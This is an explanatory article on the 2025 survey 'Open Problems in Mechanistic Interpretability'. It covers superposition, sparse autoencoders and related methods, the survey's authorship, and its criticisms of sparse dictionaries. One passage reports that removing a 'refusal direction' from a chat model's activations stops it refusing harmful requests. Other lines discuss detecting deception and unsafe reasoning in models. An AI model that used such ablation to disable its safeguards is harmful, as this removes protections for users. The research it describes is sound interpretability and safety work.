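# "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (2025): the survey, its criticism of sparse dictionary methods, and its reception

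## What must a reader know about neural networks and sparse dictionaries to follow the survey?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal mechanisms of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveys what the field had yet to solve. Its 29 authors worked at AI companies, universities and independent research organisations. They released it as a preprint in January 2025 and published a revised version in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research that September. Much of the survey criticises sparse dictionary learning, then the field's most popular method for breaking a network into parts. To follow that criticism, a reader needs to know roughly what the method does and what it assumes about networks.

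### Weights, activations and the parts of a network

A neural network is a series of calculations on lists of numbers, called vectors. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer then multiplies the vector by a table of numbers, adds a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule. The most important rule here is the rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without nonlinear rules, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

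The numbers in the tables are the weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes between input and output, so they change with the input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output coordinate of one of these multiplications, and its activation as the value it takes on a given input. A layer with 512 neurons therefore has a 512-dimensional activation space, and each input corresponds to one point in it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "neuron" more narrowly, for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for instance because a rectifier acts on each of them separately.

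Modern language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much to draw on each earlier token and carries over information from them. The other block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies the nonlinear rule and shrinks the result again. Both blocks add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that, for representations of this type, one could transform the coordinates with an invertible linear map and undo the map in the weights that follow without changing the model's output.

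The obvious way to study such a network is to examine each neuron and find out what activates it. This works for some neurons in image classifiers, such as those that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, and even image models have many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model of their own, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who sees that neuron activate learns rather little about what the model is processing. Sharkey and colleagues hold that attention heads and whole layers are also poor units of explanation, since a component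 can take part in several tasks and share a single task with many others.

### Features, directions and superposition

If neurons are the wrong unit for analyzing a network, the right one should be what researchers call a feature. Roughly, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "a dog is in the picture". Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but that would exclude chemical structure that a protein-folding network might rely on and no human has yet described. Or it could be a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used the third definition, though they admitted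 that it is slightly circular.

Where in the activations would a feature sit? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the strength of the feature is the length along that direction. In symbols, an activation vector h is approximately

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_n w_n

where each w is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one feature on the present input. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words: subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the one for "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". Only the last step has to be linear. The network may compute "this text is in French" from the text by a very nonlinear route, provided that it then writes the answer along a fixed direction. There are reasons to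 expect this format. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. It remains a hypothesis, though, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues note recent work in which interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

The hypothesis seems to limit the number of features. A 512-dimensional space can fit only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but text must have many more properties worth tracking. The proposed solution is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is plausible for two reasons. First, the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension, so a wide layer can fit a very large number of them. Second, features are sparse, meaning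 that only a few are active at once. Most text does not mention Martin Luther King, for example, so the direction for him will seldom interfere with the others.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. They used artificial inputs in which each entry stood for one feature and was either zero, with a set probability, or a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed each input x into fewer dimensions by h = Wx, then produced a reconstruction x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and b is a vector of constants. Training penalised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity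 it kept four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions. The experiment shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle how far large networks rely on it.

### Three features in two dimensions

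The smallest case that shows both the benefit and the cost has three features in a plane. Place three unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two directions is their inner product, which here is −0.5 for every pair. We can read a feature back by taking the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and passing the result through a rectifier.

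If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is w₁ and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative values are interference from feature 1 in the readouts of features 2 and 3. The rectifier sets them to zero, leaving 1, 0, 0, which matches the true feature strengths exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and note that recovery is exact at any strength when only one feature is active.

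Now suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. The activation vector is w₁ + w₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The readout for feature 1 is 0.5, which is its own contribution of 1 minus 0.5 of interference from feature 2. The readout for feature 2 is 0.5 for the same reason. The third readout is −1, which the rectifier sets to 0. The decoder therefore identifies the right two features but gives each half its true strength. If all three features are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

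Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours as the features, with red, green and blue as the three directions. A dark red made of one third of full red then lands on the same point as a salmon pink made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the colours may be present, each point again matches only one combination of strengths. The simple readout above still gets those strengths wrong, and recovering them takes a more sophisticated decoder that uses the rule that at least one colour is missing. How much a network can store in superposition therefore depends partly on the decoder.

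Whether sharing dimensions is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more are active together on about one in twenty of the inputs where any is active. Shi and colleagues analyse the general case of two on-or-off features that share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each feature is active with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at 5 per cent its error is a tenth as large.

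Superposition and polysemanticity are easily confused because superposition would explain polysemanticity. When features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each align with one of two neurons, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and do not overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the feature directions overlap and the features can be read back, without reference to individual neurons.

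Bricken and colleagues found that a neuron can also become polysemantic, responding to more than one feature, without superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and exactly one of four features is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next word. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. They had hoped to train networks whose neurons each responded to a single feature, and this result was one of their reasons for analysing ordinary networks after training instead.

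### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, researchers can try to recover that set from a large sample of activations. This method, sparse dictionary learning, searches for a set of directions, called a dictionary, in which every activation vector is a sum of only a few entries. Researchers don't specify beforehand which concepts to look for.

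The commonest version is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying while the model itself stays frozen. It has two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

where z is usually much longer than x. Each entry of z is a latent. The rectifier ensures that no latent is negative and that many are exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

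x′ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is the dictionary direction that belongs to one latent, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts both tables and both constants to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction, so minimizing it preserves information. The second term grows with total latent activity, so minimizing it pushes the autoencoder to explain each vector with as little activity as possible. A larger λ gives the second term more weight, which drives more latents to zero but makes the reconstruction worse. The dictionary directions must keep a fixed length, which Bricken and colleagues set at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the second term by shrinking the latents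 and stretching the directions.

The triangle of the previous example shows what the second term does. Suppose the SAE is trained on many activation vectors from that little network, most of them with one active feature of strength 1. A dictionary of the three true directions reconstructs such a vector perfectly with one latent at strength 1, so the penalty is λ. A dictionary of four directions along the two axes (right, left, up and down) also reconstructs it perfectly, so the squared error is the same for both. But the second dictionary needs two latents to build w₂, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is 1.37λ. The penalty therefore favors the true directions, but only because the features are sparse. For the vector w₁ + w₂, with two features active, the penalty for an exact reconstruction is 2λ with the true directions and still only 1.37λ with the axes. If such inputs were common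 enough, the SAE would have a lower loss with the wrong dictionary.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a variant called the TopK autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps the K largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the decoder's constant from x before encoding it. They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight for each neuron. Some latents stopped activating during training, and the team periodically reset them.

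The encoder is deliberately simple, consisting of a single multiplication and a rectifier. There is no known fast, general method for finding the exact sparsest description of a vector, but there are more powerful approximate methods than this one. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE is built much like the model's own MLP block, so its ability to recover features should be similar.

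A trained SAE yields latents that have numbers but no names. To interpret one, researchers collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they share, or have a language model do this, since a dictionary can hold far too many latents to label by hand. Latents in early dictionaries received labels such as "Arabic text". A latent is a product of the SAE's training, however, while a feature is supposed to belong to the model. Whether the two coincide is an empirical question, which the survey discusses at length. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are made of features in any deep sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

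An ordinary SAE describes the network's state at one place, but not how the network gets from that state to the next. A transcoder takes the activations that enter an MLP block and learns to produce the activations that come out. The encoder and sparsity pressure are the same as in an SAE, but the squared error compares the prediction with the block's true output. The transcoder can then replace the block, and each latent links something in the block's input to something in its output. A crosscoder uses a single set of latents to encode the activations of several layers and reconstruct all of them, with a separate decoder direction for each layer. A feature that persists through ten layers can then appear as one latent, whereas ten separate SAEs would each learn their own copy. Sharkey and colleagues classify all three methods as sparse dictionary learning.

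### Circuits, probes and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. The components may be attention heads, neurons or dictionary latents. Much of the field's work consists of finding circuits and arguing that they explain the behaviour being studied.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen concept from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present in those activations, but the network may not use it. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present. For two features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout never accounts for more than half the variance of either, however rarely the two occur together, while a rectifier recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare.

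In a causal intervention, a researcher changes a value inside the model and observes how the output changes. Ablation removes the value, typically by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces it with the value from another input. For example, a researcher might run a model on a question about the capital of France, insert an activation recorded on the same question about Italy, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that activation carries information about the country that the model uses to answer.

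### The field in late 2024

According to Sharkey and colleagues, sparse dictionary learning was the most popular unsupervised method for decomposing a network when they wrote, and it had risen quickly. Early landmarks included the work of Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, which Sharkey co-wrote. Huben and colleagues hoped their techniques would be a step towards what they called the ambitious dream of "enumerative safety", which means explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features and using that explanation to guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive people.

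Researchers had listed open problems in the field before the survey. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote the survey, posted *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of research projects that a newcomer could pick up. It included instalments on toy language models, circuits in real models, networks trained on algorithmic tasks, and polysemanticity and superposition. The interpretability team at Apollo Research, where Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai worked, later published its own project ideas. The team praised Nanda's list as very useful to people entering the field, but by then the list was more than a year and a half old, and some researchers no longer considered parts of it to be at the frontier.

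Räuker and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on the interpretability of neural networks broadly and sorted methods by the part of the network they explain, such as weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. They sharply criticised what the research had delivered. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) reviewed only mechanistic interpretability. They explained its basic concepts and its methods for causally analysing model behaviour, and weighed how it could help safety against the risk that the same knowledge would make AI systems more capable. They asked for clearer concepts, common standards and techniques that would scale to larger models.

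## Who wrote the survey, and how does it sort the field's problems?

The survey has 29 authors from 18 organisations, counting the joint entry for King's College London and Imperial College London as one. Six, including the first two listed, Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Seven worked at companies: three at Anthropic, two at Google DeepMind and one each at the start-ups Goodfire and Leap Laboratories. Nine were at universities, including three at MIT. The other seven came from smaller research groups such as EleutherAI, FAR AI and Timaeus. None gave OpenAI as an affiliation, though two of them, Jeff Wu and William Saunders, had co-written OpenAI's 2023 work on using one language model to explain the neurons of another.

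Many of these people had built or tested the methods that the survey criticises. Sharkey co-wrote one of the early papers on sparse autoencoders, and Joseph Bloom co-wrote the paper that described feature absorption, one of the defects that the survey lists. Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Stefan Heimersheim also helped develop a rival method that decomposes a network's parameters, which may have influenced the survey's recommendation of that direction.

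### Many contributors and two main editors

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work and commented on it at various stages. Sharkey managed the project. According to the contribution statement at the end of the paper, he played a major part in planning, writing and editing it, coordinated the other contributors, and combined their perspectives where necessary. Chughtai did much of the framing, writing and editing of the final manuscript and drew all the figures. All 29 authors helped with the initial writing and editing of various sections and gave feedback on drafts, but the statement does not list who worked on which section.

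A notice on the preprint's opening pages also describes the text as a synthesis of the authors' views, made by Apollo Research on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, and states that these views are not necessarily those of any individual author or institution. The journal version has no such notice beside its abstract. However, its contribution statement is nearly the same as the preprint's, with Jessica Rumbelow's initials added, so the caution seems to apply to both versions.

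This limits what anyone can cite the survey for. One of its subheadings reads "Sparsity is not a good proxy for interpretability", but that doesn't show that Neel Nanda, who is an author, thinks so, let alone Google DeepMind. The survey's "we" is best read as an edited position that a large group was willing to sign. To find an individual's opinion, a reader has to look at work that person signed alone or with a few others. For example, Chughtai and Bushnaq published the post *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed* in January 2025. Sharkey and colleagues cite it for the complaint that researchers study activations and pay little attention to how the weights compute them, and that complaint can safely be attributed to Chughtai and Bushnaq. For most of the survey's claims, its authors have signed no such separate work, or the work is not easy to find.

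In a few places, the survey gives both sides of a dispute where a single author would probably have chosen one. For example, it counts feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one latent into several narrower ones, among the signs that sparsity fails as a target. It then adds in brackets that researchers dispute whether feature splitting is a problem at all. Similarly, the passage on practical value first reports the charge that interpretability researchers have judged their tools too generously, then replies that a method need not beat every alternative to be worth developing.

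### What counts as understanding, and what counts as mechanistic

The survey defines understanding in unusually practical terms. Someone understands a network's decision-making process if they can use knowledge of the underlying mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling its behaviour more precisely or designing a better network.

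Under this definition, understanding a model requires knowledge of its mechanisms. Someone who has watched a model answer thousands of arithmetic questions may predict its next answer well, but does not understand it in this sense, because the prediction makes no use of what happens inside. The knowledge must also be enough either to predict the model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs or to achieve some practical goal. Nobody can do the first for a large language model, but the second is much easier. Andy Arditi and colleagues, in 2024 work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, found a direction in the activations of chat models that is causally important for refusing harmful requests. A researcher who stops a model from refusing by removing that direction has used knowledge of its internals, and so has some understanding of it, without being able to predict much else that the model does.

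The definition therefore covers both people who want a complete account of a network and people who want a tool that works. It sets no threshold for success. The omission is probably deliberate, since it would be hard to write a threshold that all 29 authors accepted.

The authors then separate mechanistic interpretability from two other kinds of interpretability research, presented roughly in the order they became prominent. Much of the early work used models that people can read directly, such as decision trees and linear models, and researchers still build interpretable systems. When larger image networks arrived, researchers began to ask why a model had made a particular decision. They developed attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a given output. A typical result is a heat map over a photograph that marks the pixels that contributed most to the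 label "dog".

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a model solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues connect the field's rise to models such as the image classifier Inception and the language model GPT-3, which handled a striking range of inputs outside their training data. For the photograph, a mechanistic researcher would ask what computation the network applies to dogs in general, including dogs in poses and settings absent from its training data. The work rests on a hypothesis from deep learning that networks generalise because they use the same internal steps for many different inputs. If that is right, an account of one component explains behaviour on all the inputs for which the network uses it. The more a network has memorised separate cases, the less general mechanism there is to find.

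"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" acknowledges that researchers use the term "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, partly for cultural reasons. The survey uses it broadly, for work on the mechanisms underlying generalisation, which includes probes as well as circuits and sparse dictionaries. The three kinds of research also overlap in practice. Attribution methods reappear later in the survey as tools for describing components, and models that are interpretable by design reappear as a possible way to avoid taking apart a trained network.

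### Reverse engineering and the search for known concepts

The survey distinguishes two approaches within mechanistic interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers start by dividing the network into components, then try to find out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a human concept, such as truthfulness, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it.

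Reverse engineering is useful because networks may rely on concepts nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues give several examples. Image classifiers tend to recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape. Others have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small transformer trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Other networks predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do unaided.

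"Fingers" is an ordinary concept, and a researcher with labelled photographs could have trained a probe for it, but only after knowing to look for it. For protein structure, by contrast, there may be no word for what the network represents, in which case no labelled examples could exist. Both cases show that a list of human concepts can miss what a network uses, but not how often this happens in a language model, which learned from human writing.

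Reverse engineering has three steps, and the survey's discussion of methods follows them:

1. **Decomposition** divides the network into simpler parts. These could be neurons, attention heads, the latents of a sparse dictionary, or something else.
2. **Description** produces a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact.
3. **Validation** tests the hypothesis.

For example, suppose a trained dictionary contains a latent that seems to respond to Arabic text. Training the dictionary was the decomposition step. A researcher can then describe the latent by looking in either of two directions, one of which is backwards, to what activates it. Researchers usually start with the inputs on which the latent is most active, then use attribution methods to estimate which words in those inputs mattered. Feature synthesis constructs an artificial input that activates the latent as strongly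 as possible.

The researcher can also look at what the latent does once it is active. A method called the logit lens converts an internal vector into scores for each possible next token, using the table that the model normally applies only to its last vector. If Arabic tokens score highly, the latent probably promotes Arabic output. This captures only the latent's direct effect. The latent may also affect the output through later layers, and to measure that, the researcher has to change the latent's value and run the rest of the model. Sharkey and colleagues would prefer a description to cover both causes and effects.

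All of this yields a hypothesis, which has to pass tests on new text. If it fails, the authors say, researchers must improve either the description or the decomposition. But a failed test does not by itself show which of the two was wrong. The latent may respond to right-to-left scripts, which would make "Arabic" a poor label, or the dictionary may have merged two of the model's features, in which case no short label would fit. This is one reason why doubts about sparse dictionaries extend to everything built on them.

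Concept-based work avoids the problem of labelling because researchers choose the label first. To train a probe, they need inputs marked for the concept, such as true and false statements. Someone must define the concept well enough to mark these examples, so the method cannot reveal an unexpected concept. Sharkey and colleagues discuss contrast-consistent search, which partly avoids this limitation. It looks for an axis in activation space along which opposite propositions receive consistent probabilities. It doesn't need labels for which statements are true, but someone still has to construct pairs of clear positive and negative cases. Another option is to build the concepts in during training. A concept bottleneck model must first predict a set of human concepts and then base its answer on them, which makes the concepts more likely to affect the output.

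Much research combines the two approaches. In circuit discovery, which the survey treats as a case study, researchers choose a task that the model can perform and assemble a dataset for it. They represent the model as a graph of components and connections, use interventions to find the part of the graph that matters for the task, and then describe and test the pieces. The search inside the network is reverse engineering, but people defined the task, and the network may not divide its computation into the same tasks. The survey's two categories are therefore more useful for identifying where a study relies on a human assumption than for classifying whole studies.

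### Priorities that depend on the goal

Sharkey and colleagues name three groups of open problems in their abstract, which they kept in the journal version. The methods need conceptual and practical improvement, researchers have yet to work out how best to apply them, and the field faces what the authors call socio-technical challenges, including its connection with policy and its disagreements over aims. The journal version has 18 pages on methods, eight on applications and three on socio-technical problems.

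Although the authors set out to discuss which directions the field would benefit most from prioritising, they do not rank the problems. Readers of the survey have to choose a goal before they can pick a project, whereas they can pick one directly from Apollo Research's earlier list of project ideas. The Apollo team had just finished several projects and drew up that list to decide what to do next. Apollo published it because there were more ideas than the team could pursue.

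Sharkey and colleagues link goals to methods at the start of the section on applications, where they describe four ways in which goals differ. A goal may depend more on better decomposition or on better description. It may require an account of a few components or of the entire model. It may concern a narrow range of inputs or every input the model could receive. It may require studying only the finished model or also following how mechanisms form during training. The table applies these distinctions to some of the goals they discuss.

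| Goal | What researchers must be able to isolate | How good the descriptions must be |
|---|---|---|
| Check a model for signs of unsafe reasoning | Components active on the inputs of concern | Shallow, correlational descriptions may do |
| Flag outputs that the model produces for abnormal reasons | Individual mechanisms, reliably separated | Deep descriptions may be unnecessary |
| Edit a piece of knowledge without side effects | The mechanisms that hold that knowledge | Strong, so that other knowledge stays intact |
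| Show that a model has no mechanism for, say, helping to make bioweapons | All of the model's components | Basic descriptions might do |
| Predict when new capabilities will appear | Mechanisms as they change during training | They must cover the learning process |

The second, third and fourth rows all depend heavily on decomposition. Problems with sparse dictionaries occupy so much of the survey because a flawed decomposition holds back several goals at once, however well researchers describe the pieces. The authors think checks of the type in the first row, however, are probably feasible with existing methods, because a crude detector that flags both real deception and the mere recognition of deception would still catch real deception.

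The authors do state some preferences. They call the question of how to decompose networks correctly a central problem. Among applications, they argue that auditing for unsafe reasoning, debugging unexpected behaviour and monitoring deployed systems may be particularly fruitful. Their reason is that most of machine learning already works on changing what models do, while interpretability may be the only research area that tries to understand the mechanisms behind it. They also want the field to pursue scientific and engineering goals in parallel. Nearly everyone in a divided group could accept that advice, but it does little to help a funder or laboratory choose between two projects.

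### What changed in the journal version

The peer-reviewed version, published in September 2025, mostly adds material. It has a new figure outlining the core sections and a table summarising the main methods. It also covers more attribution methods, including some that score how several features act together and others designed for networks that process graphs. This wider coverage brings the survey closer to older work on explaining individual decisions, which its own scheme places outside mechanistic interpretability.

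The revision also discusses circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, after the preprint came out. The technique uses transcoders and crosscoders to trace how latents influence one another across a model's layers. Sharkey and colleagues credit it with progress on turning representations spread over several layers into a causal description, a problem the preprint had left open. They keep that problem on their list, and they keep their objections to sparse dictionaries. In the discussion of decomposition, they add a call for "very different approaches" that avoid many of the same defects. Their examples are methods that analyse a network's parameters and methods, such as deep Taylor decomposition, that divide a network according to the local functions it computes.

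Later sections changed less. The journal version introduces the term "streetlight interpretability" for research on models or behaviours that seem easier to interpret than average. The term comes from the joke about a man who searches for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. The authors concede that much of the field's work arguably fits the description. The discussion of applications now includes detecting shortcuts, which are patterns that work in training but fail when conditions change, and an example of researchers using interpretability methods to draw insights from historical astronomical tables. The section on socio-technical problems is almost unchanged from the preprint.

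The most important addition is a short paragraph at the end of the discussion of validation, where the authors accept that complete reverse engineering may never succeed for very large networks. Researchers might learn to divide a network correctly and still find the parts too complex or too numerous to use. The authors note that similar worries have led some neuroscientists to study how a neural system learns instead of the mechanisms that result. They also added "if they can be achieved" to the conclusion's mention of the field's ambitious goals. If complete reverse engineering fails, some understanding as the survey defines it would still be possible, because researchers could reach practical goals with a partial account of the network.

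## How much of a model's computation do sparse dictionaries capture?

Sharkey and colleagues make eight criticisms of sparse dictionary learning, and six are about what it leaves out. Dictionaries reconstruct activations with large errors, cost a lot to train, assume linear representations, ignore how features are arranged in space, fit attention heads and multi-layer representations badly, and describe activations instead of mechanisms. The other two are about whether latents are the right units and whether they are useful in practice.

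### Reconstruction error and the replacement test

The squared error of an SAE is hard to interpret because a model may depend heavily on a small component of an activation vector. Suppose the vector is (10, 1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (10, 0). The squared error is 1, about 1 per cent of the vector's squared length. But if the next layer uses only the second coordinate, the reconstruction has lost all the information that layer uses.

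The replacement test measures how much the dictionary's reconstruction errors affect the model's output. Researchers run the model on ordinary text up to the layer where they trained the dictionary. They encode the activation vector x, decode it to get x′, replace x with x′, and run the remaining layers. They then compare how well the model predicts the next token with and without the replacement. If the predictions get worse, x′ lacks or distorts something that the later layers use.

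Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Sharkey and colleagues report that when the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's prediction loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Prediction loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a tenfold cut in compute raises loss by a much smaller proportion and doesn't mean that the model lost 90 per cent of its ability. Still, a tenfold difference in compute can separate a leading model from an older one, and the abilities gained from the extra compute may be the ones that researchers most want to explain.

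*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov et al., 2024) studied a far smaller model, GPT-2 small, on a task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used supervision to build dictionaries for this task, then judged SAEs against them. According to Sharkey and colleagues, reconstructions from SAEs lowered the model's performance by 10 per cent when the SAEs were trained on data from the task, and by 40 per cent when they were trained on the full range of text. Most users would probably get a drop closer to 40 per cent, since they can't train a new dictionary for every task.

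Larger dictionaries have lower reconstruction error, and Gao and colleagues found that the error falls at a predictable rate. A dictionary with one latent for every activation vector in the data would have ideal accuracy and sparsity, because it would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent. But it would explain nothing, because it would only list the inputs. At some smaller size, more latents stop adding to our understanding, and the reconstruction error doesn't show where that happens.

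Another remedy is to keep the error in the analysis by treating the difference x − x′ as an extra component, called an error node. The latents and the error node add up to exactly x, so the model's output doesn't change. But the output would stay the same with any dictionary, however bad. With no latents at all, the error node would equal x. Sharkey and colleagues write that error nodes contain "everything else", and nobody has interpreted what is in them.

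The part of the activations that sparse dictionaries fail to reconstruct seems to be more than noise. In 2024 work that the survey cites, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation vector can predict much of the error's direction and size. Current dictionaries therefore probably miss some kinds of structure systematically. Sharkey and colleagues see some hope in this, since better training methods might recover predictable structure.

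### The cost of training dictionaries

Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, typically with more parameters than the layer itself. Sharkey and colleagues thought dictionaries probably required a lot of compute relative to the model. They could not say how that ratio would change as models grew, because no one had publicly applied the method to every vector space in a model.

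Two months after the preprint, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gave more specific figures. The researchers trained dictionaries that covered all the MLP blocks of two language models, and estimated how long the same method would take on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. A dictionary of 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a chip commonly used for AI training. A dictionary of 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours, which a cluster of 64 H100s could finish in two and a half days.

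Many research groups can afford these sums, so the criticism looks weaker for models of that size. The two estimates aren't enough to determine how costs must scale, because the larger run also used three times as many training tokens. They also aren't enough to determine what an adequate dictionary would cost. The biggest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million latents and used about 16 billion tokens, but its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7 per cent.

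### Concepts that need more than one direction

Sparse dictionaries also depend on the linear representation hypothesis, in which models represent concepts as vectors that add together, and the length of each vector gives the concept's strength. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which this is true of some concepts, from a strong version, in which it is true of all of them.

The evidence for the weak version is good. Linear probes often work, researchers can steer a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, and SAEs find many latents that seem interpretable. But according to work that the survey cites, the strong version is false for at least some models. A dictionary can cover a whole computation only if something close to the strong version is true, because anything that isn't represented as a direction will end up in the reconstruction error or split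 across many latents.

In the discussion under the post *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, its author defines a feature as a linear direction with a specific function in the model. The author takes the hypothesis to imply an even stronger claim, that researchers can usefully break down any mechanism into such features. A single mechanism that they can't usefully break down this way would count against the hypothesis. A complaint in the same discussion is that researchers often left the hypothesis vague, which made it hard to disprove.

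Some earlier work also assumed that every feature is one-dimensional. The standard counterexample is the days of the week, for which Engels and colleagues described circular features in 2024. If the seven days are spaced about 51 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the horizontal direction. Any other single direction captures the circle just as incompletely, so the natural unit is the whole plane.

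A circle of this kind refutes only the assumption that a feature must be a single direction. It leaves most of the hypothesis intact, since a network can still add the day's vector to the vectors for other concepts. Sharkey and colleagues describe the one-dimensional definition as refuted and say the hypothesis has since been clarified.

An SAE with enough latents could reconstruct the seven points exactly by giving each day its own direction, with one latent active at strength 1 for each day. A researcher would then find a "Monday" latent, a "Tuesday" latent and so on. But suppose the network computes the day two days later by rotating the vector by 103 degrees. This is one rule on the circle but seven separate rules in terms of the latents, and a list of the latents doesn't show what those seven rules have in common.

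The same example illustrates the survey's objection about geometry. Sharkey and colleagues say that sparse dictionary learning treats activations as a "bag of features" with no internal structure, even though features' relative positions seem to reflect their meaning and function. If only the relations between neighbouring features matter, researchers may be able to study small groups of latents and keep the rest of the method, but the problem may be fundamental if a network depends on the relations among all its features at once.

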